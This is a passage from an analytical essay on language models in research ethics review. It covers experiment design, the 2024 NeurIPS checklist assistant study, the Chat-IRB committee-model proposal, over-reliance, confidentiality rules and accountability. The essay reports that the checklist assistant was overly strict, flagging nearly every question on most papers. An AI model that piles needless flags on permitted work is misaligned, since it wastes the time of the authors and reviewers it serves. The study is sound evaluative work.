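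To find out what discussion adds, researchers would need to compare versions with and without it, using the same model, cases and computing budget. For example, if six agents each write a 500-word review and two 500-word replies, they produce 9,000 words, enough for 18 separate reviews without discussion.

| Version, all with the same budget | What it adds to the version above |
|---|---|
| One agent that drafts a review and keeps revising it | |
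| 18 separate reviews with identical instructions, combined into one | repeated attempts |
| 18 separate reviews by agents in six different roles, combined into one | roles |
| Six reviews in different roles, followed by debate | discussion |

Each version would submit the same number of issues, because otherwise 18 reviews could achieve high recall just by listing more issues. At least three human experts would review every case independently. They would then judge any issues they had not raised themselves, without knowing which version had raised them. Some of the proposals should be sound, so the test also measures false alarms. For severity ratings, researchers could compare the median of the separate ratings with those given after debate. They should also check whether the agents' disagreements resemble the experts'.

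Recording when the agents raise and drop each issue would show whether discussion uncovers new problems, removes false alarms or discards valid concerns. Running the system once with EthicsLLM and once with an ordinary model would separate the effect of special training from the effect of debate.

Ten proposals, the number in Mirror's test, would probably be too few to show whether debate improves on separate reviews. Suppose experts find five issues in each proposal. If 15% of all these issues are found only through debate and 5% only through separate reviews, debate raises recall by ten percentage points. With 50 issues, the margin of error is about 12 points, even if we treat the issues as independent. With 60 proposals and 300 issues, it falls to about five points, which would be enough to detect the improvement.

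## What happens when people rely on model reviews?

A model that does well in a test can still make ethics review worse, because people work differently once they have it. Applicants may write their applications to satisfy the model, and reviewers may stop looking for problems it didn't mention. Comparing a model's list of harms with an expert panel's list can't detect either change.

### Authors and the NeurIPS checklist assistant

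In 2024, NeurIPS authors could try a checklist assistant before submitting their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes how they used it. The assistant ran on GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced, and only the submitting authors saw its output. For each of the 15 checklist questions, the model read the paper along with the author's answer and justification, then wrote comments and marked the answer green for "no significant concerns" or orange for "needs improvement".

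Authors made 234 submissions, covering 184 papers. Of the 63 people who also completed a survey afterwards, roughly 90% had expected the assistant to be useful before trying it, and about 70% found it useful. About 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. Two thirds of the submissions had no response to the later survey. People who responded had started with similar expectations to those who didn't, but authors with a bad experience may still have been less likely to respond.

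Fifty-two responses described problems, including inaccuracy in 20 and excessive strictness in 14. Many authors complained about being asked for things already in the paper. In one case, the model wrongly classified a study as involving human subjects because the paper discussed "interpretability".

The complaint about strictness seems fair. Every checklist received between eight and 13 orange marks out of 15, and more than half received at least 12. The model often accepted "not applicable" on the three questions about theory, human subjects and risks to participants, so it seems to have flagged nearly all of the other 12 in a typical paper. This is partly because Goldberg and colleagues used the same colour for minor suggestions and critical problems, so authors couldn't tell from the marks which ones were urgent.

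If a model raised 12 flags on each of 500 applications, a board that spent five minutes on each flag would need 500 hours to check them.

Another problem was that scores on the ethics question, which concerned compliance with the conference's code, varied about as much when the model reread the same paper as they did between papers. On the other 14 questions, scores varied less between rereadings than between papers. The model may have been scoring ethics more or less at random, or nearly all the papers may have deserved the same score, and in either case authors learned little from their ethics scores.

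Authors submitted 40 of the papers more than once. Between the first and second attempts, they changed at least one checklist answer for 22 papers and at least one justification for 39. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer on societal impacts from "not applicable" to "yes", possibly because the assistant prompted them to think about harm.

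Most of this evidence shows that authors explained themselves at greater length. It doesn't show that they changed their research, because Goldberg and colleagues compared the checklists, not the papers. In the survey, 14 people planned to improve their justifications, and six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing. The study also had no control group, and authors often revise papers before a deadline, so they might have made some of these changes anyway.

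When authors rewrote a justification, its score improved only 13% of the time and fell 5% of the time. When they changed neither the answer nor the justification, the score still changed 19% of the time, usually for the worse, although edits to the paper may explain some of this. Goldberg and colleagues also found that unfounded justifications could raise the assistant's scores.

### A model built for one committee

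*Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving models to reviewers as well. Each committee would have its own model. Developers would train a general model on regulations and writing about research ethics, then train it further on the applications, decision letters and minutes of the committee's institution. The model could also look up past decisions and current policies while working on a case.

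The first of the model's four jobs would be to screen applications for missing information and recommend whether each needs full review, needs only expedited review or is exempt. An error here could do more damage than a poor report, because if staff follow a mistaken recommendation to exempt a study, the committee may never discuss it.

The second job is writing a preliminary review, with a summary, relevant past cases and a tentative assessment of risks and benefits. The third is checking consistency. The model would compare the committee's proposed decision with earlier ones and prompt members to justify any difference or reconsider. It would also compare the submitted protocol with the version the funder approved and the description in the consent form. Finally, members could question the model during meetings and ask it to find precedents or literature.

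Comparing documents is probably the safest of these uses. If the protocol specifies four blood samples and the consent form mentions two, anyone can confirm the mistake in a minute. Checking decisions against precedent is riskier, because members would have to justify departing from an earlier decision but could repeat a mistaken one without explanation.

Seah has since addressed this in SPIRIT's *Chat-IRB?*, an interview with a research-ethics education site. He prefers "decision summary" to "precedent" because he thinks committees should be free to depart from old decisions for good reasons and to disregard mistaken ones. That is the right principle, but members short of time may still find it easier to follow an old decision than to write a justification for departing from it.

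If each committee used its own model, no single developer would settle the questions on which committees disagree, but the disagreement would remain. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this especially in social research, where risks such as damage to reputation are harder to quantify than a drug's side effects. They hope each committee would at least become more consistent in its own decisions.

One proposal for using language models in ethics review calls for pilot studies before anyone draws firm conclusions about whether this works. Testing would compare a model's reasoning and recommendations with past human decisions. After deployment, regular audits would compare the model's output with the ethics committee's final decisions, and developers would use the differences to retrain the model.

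If committee members start accepting whatever the model recommends, its agreement with their final decisions will rise, and the audits will make the model look better even though members are checking it less. Retraining the model on those decisions would then reinforce its mistakes. Committees could guard against this by reviewing a random sample of applications without the model and comparing the results.

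### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Whether a model helps a committee depends on how members use its list of problems. Suppose an application has ten real problems. The committee would find six by itself, and the model finds five, four of which are among the committee's six. If members do their usual review and then read the model's list, they end up with seven problems. If they only check the model's list, they end up with five, one fewer than they would have found without it. The overlap between the model's list and the committee's independent list is the same in both cases, so measuring agreement between those lists can't show whether the model will help.

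Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that ethics committee members may defer to output that looks logical and authoritative, and that their critical thinking may gradually erode as a result. They suggest training members to question the output, adding reminders that the model can be wrong, and setting rules for when human judgement takes precedence.

These measures seem too weak, particularly the reminders, which members will probably stop reading after a few dozen. The order of work matters more. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that the preliminary report could be a starting point for human review, so members might read the model's opinion before forming their own. Having at least one member list the problems before reading the report would be safer. This would take some of the time the model was supposed to save, and a committee with a long backlog will be tempted to skip it.

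A pilot could directly measure how a model's report affects human reviewers. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to see the report before reading an application, after reading it, or not at all. They would then compare how many genuine problems each group found and how long each group took. Some reports should deliberately omit a serious problem, to test whether reviewers still find it.

A better model may let more serious problems through if committee members trust it and check its reviews less carefully. Suppose a model misses ten of 100 serious problems and careful members catch eight of those, so two get through. An improved model misses only four, but members have come to trust it and catch just one, so three get through. A model that missed only one would let fewer problems through than either, even with no human check.

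Porsdam Mann and colleagues also suggest that people can inspect how reasoning models reach a conclusion, because these models write out intermediate steps before answering. But they also say this written reasoning might make committee members too deferential. In the interview, Seah argues against treating these steps as a solution to the problem of explaining a model's output until someone has validated tools built for ethics review. He also doubts that every committee has the expertise to evaluate the reasoning.

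Loss of skill is a slower problem. A new member presumably learns to review by reading applications and hearing colleagues raise problems he or she missed. A member who mainly edits a model's drafts gets less of this practice, and the committee may not notice the effect until the model fails on an unusual case.

Seah replies that many committees have little ethical expertise to lose. In slides on the same proposal, he points out that the law does not explicitly require members to have any, and that many have taken only a basic training course. He therefore asks in the interview whether some deference to an accurate and reliable model might be justified.

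A language model might help a committee that has no ethicists if the model had passed a demanding test on cases like the committee's own. But such a committee is the least able to notice when the model is wrong, so it would have to depend on outside experts to test the model repeatedly. Recruiting an ethicist would solve more of the committee's problem than buying software.

### Confidential applications and old biases

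An application to an ethics committee can contain unpublished ideas, commercial secrets and sensitive details about patients. Newcastle University's *Ethics Guidance Note AI and Research Ethics* therefore tells its reviewers that using AI tools to support ethics review is "not appropriate" and may in some cases break the law.

Grant review raises a similar problem, and Australia's rules for it have loosened. In 2023, the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC, 2023) barred reviewers from entering any part of an application into an AI system. By April 2026, a joint statement from the NHMRC and the Australian Research Council (ARC and NHMRC, 2026) allowed reviewers to use AI to improve the wording of their comments, but required them to evaluate and score the applications themselves. Reviewers should enter as little information as possible and treat anything they enter as potentially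 public.

The Swiss National Science Foundation's (SNSF) *New guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence in peer reviews* require reviewers who use AI to disclose it and to make sure that the tool neither stores the proposal permanently nor uses it for training. The rules on storage and training address the confidentiality problem more precisely than a ban does, though a funder can't easily check a reviewer's settings.

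Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest running a smaller open model on the institution's own servers, which would keep applications away from an outside company but wouldn't stop leaks within the institution. They also want investigators to be able to screen their own drafts. If the same system can look up other teams' applications, it might reveal one group's unpublished plans to another, so the version for applicants should probably have access only to rules and public guidance.

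A model can inherit the gaps in a committee's experience as well as the bias Grohmann warned about. If the committee has rarely reviewed research with a particular group, the model may have little evidence about what matters to that group. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose audits, corrections to the training data and feedback from a wide range of people. Seah argues in the interview that a model has an advantage here because its developers can monitor and retrain it, whereas a person who learns of a bias may not be able to correct it. He would keep biased decisions in the archive only if they were labelled as biased.

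That advantage is real, but it depends on somebody recognising the bias. A higher agreement score could even be a bad sign, because a model that matches 95% of a committee's old decisions may be copying more of its unfair ones than a model that matches 85%. Seah also suggests a national database of anonymised decisions, which would help committees notice when they are unusually strict but would be less useful against a prejudice that most committees share.

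### What official guidance covers

Much official guidance on AI and research ethics covers studies that use AI rather than ethics committees' own use of it. NHMRC's *Guide for assessing research involving AI* helps Australian committees identify uses of AI that may create distinctive risks for participants. In the United States, the federal advisory committee on human research protections, SACHRP (2022), sent the health secretary recommendations on AI in human subjects research, but its documents are not official policy.

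Britain's Health Research Authority has a similar focus. In its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026), the authority promises to train committee members to review AI research confidently and to clarify what it expects of researchers who use AI to write protocols or prepare material for participants. The plan sets no rules for committees that want a model's help with their own reviews. Demand for such help could be considerable, since British committees gave final opinions on 3,990 studies in 2025.

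Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* already gives researchers a prompt asking Claude for a "pre-review" of their documents against regulations and the university's own policies. This could catch an incomplete form before the board has to return it. But if the board then screens the same documents with the same model, the second check will probably miss much of what the first one missed, and both the researchers and the board may feel reassured.

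Some boards are also trying to work out whether a model wrote the application. In *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, Thomas Harter, who chairs a hospital system's board, describes members who saw that the format of some protocols didn't follow the institution's procedures and concluded that AI had written them. That is poor evidence, since a researcher who borrowed a template from another hospital could make the same mistake. More sensibly, Harter wants boards to ask about AI use and to require either a rewrite or a disclosure, so that a person takes responsibility for the text.

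### Who answers for a wrong approval?

The case for keeping humans in charge often combines concerns about AI's limitations with the need for human accountability. Advarra's *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026) summarises a paper on the need for guidelines. Two of the paper's authors work for Advarra, which sells ethics reviews. One of them, Daniel Eisenman, thinks humans must make the final decisions because AI's reasoning and ethical judgement are limited. Mohammad Hosseini, the paper's first author, emphasises that review depends on human accountability.

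Eisenman's argument gets weaker as models improve. If a model found more real harms than experienced reviewers across many kinds of study, its limitations would no longer be a good reason to prefer the reviewers. Hosseini's argument does not depend on how well the model performs. If a participant is injured in a study that should not have gone ahead, somebody has to explain the approval and accept the consequences, which a model cannot do.

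Having a person sign the final decision only partly ensures accountability. A chair who signs 40 approvals in an afternoon after reading the model's summaries is formally responsible for all of them but may be unable to explain any. For meaningful accountability, the committee needs a record of the reasons its members accepted, including why they dismissed any warning from the model.

The legal position is less clear. SPIRIT raised the question of who should be held responsible for harm after an AI-assisted decision, and Seah left it to lawyers and policymakers. He suggested starting from existing work on doctors' liability for using medical AI, but acknowledged that it doesn't fit committees neatly. He also asked how often anyone has traced harm to a participant back to a committee's decision. A low number could mean that committees rarely cause harm or that investigators rarely look at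 their part in it.

Unclear liability could also distort how committees use the model. If members expect blame for ignoring a warning but not for following a bad recommendation, they will tend to follow the model even when they disagree with it. A committee that records its reasons for departing from the model's advice should face no more liability than one that accepts it.

Accuracy also can't settle whether a model could replace lay members. Seah's slides show a committee of at least five people, including a lay person from outside the institution. In Britain, a policy document sets out who sits on committees and how they answer for their work. The HRA's *UK Research Ethics Committee Policy Document published* (2026) announced it in April. A model could share some of the lay members' work, such as noticing that an information sheet is incomprehensible, but lay members also give people outside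 the research profession a say in what researchers may do to participants.

Replacing a lay member with a model would take away the public's vote even if the model predicted that member's vote correctly every time, just as an accurate opinion poll doesn't make an election unnecessary. Defenders of the model could reply that one or two volunteers hardly represent the public, and that a model trained on surveys could reflect far more people's opinions. That is a good reason to show committees the survey results, and perhaps to recruit more lay members, but it doesn't justify removing the existing ones.
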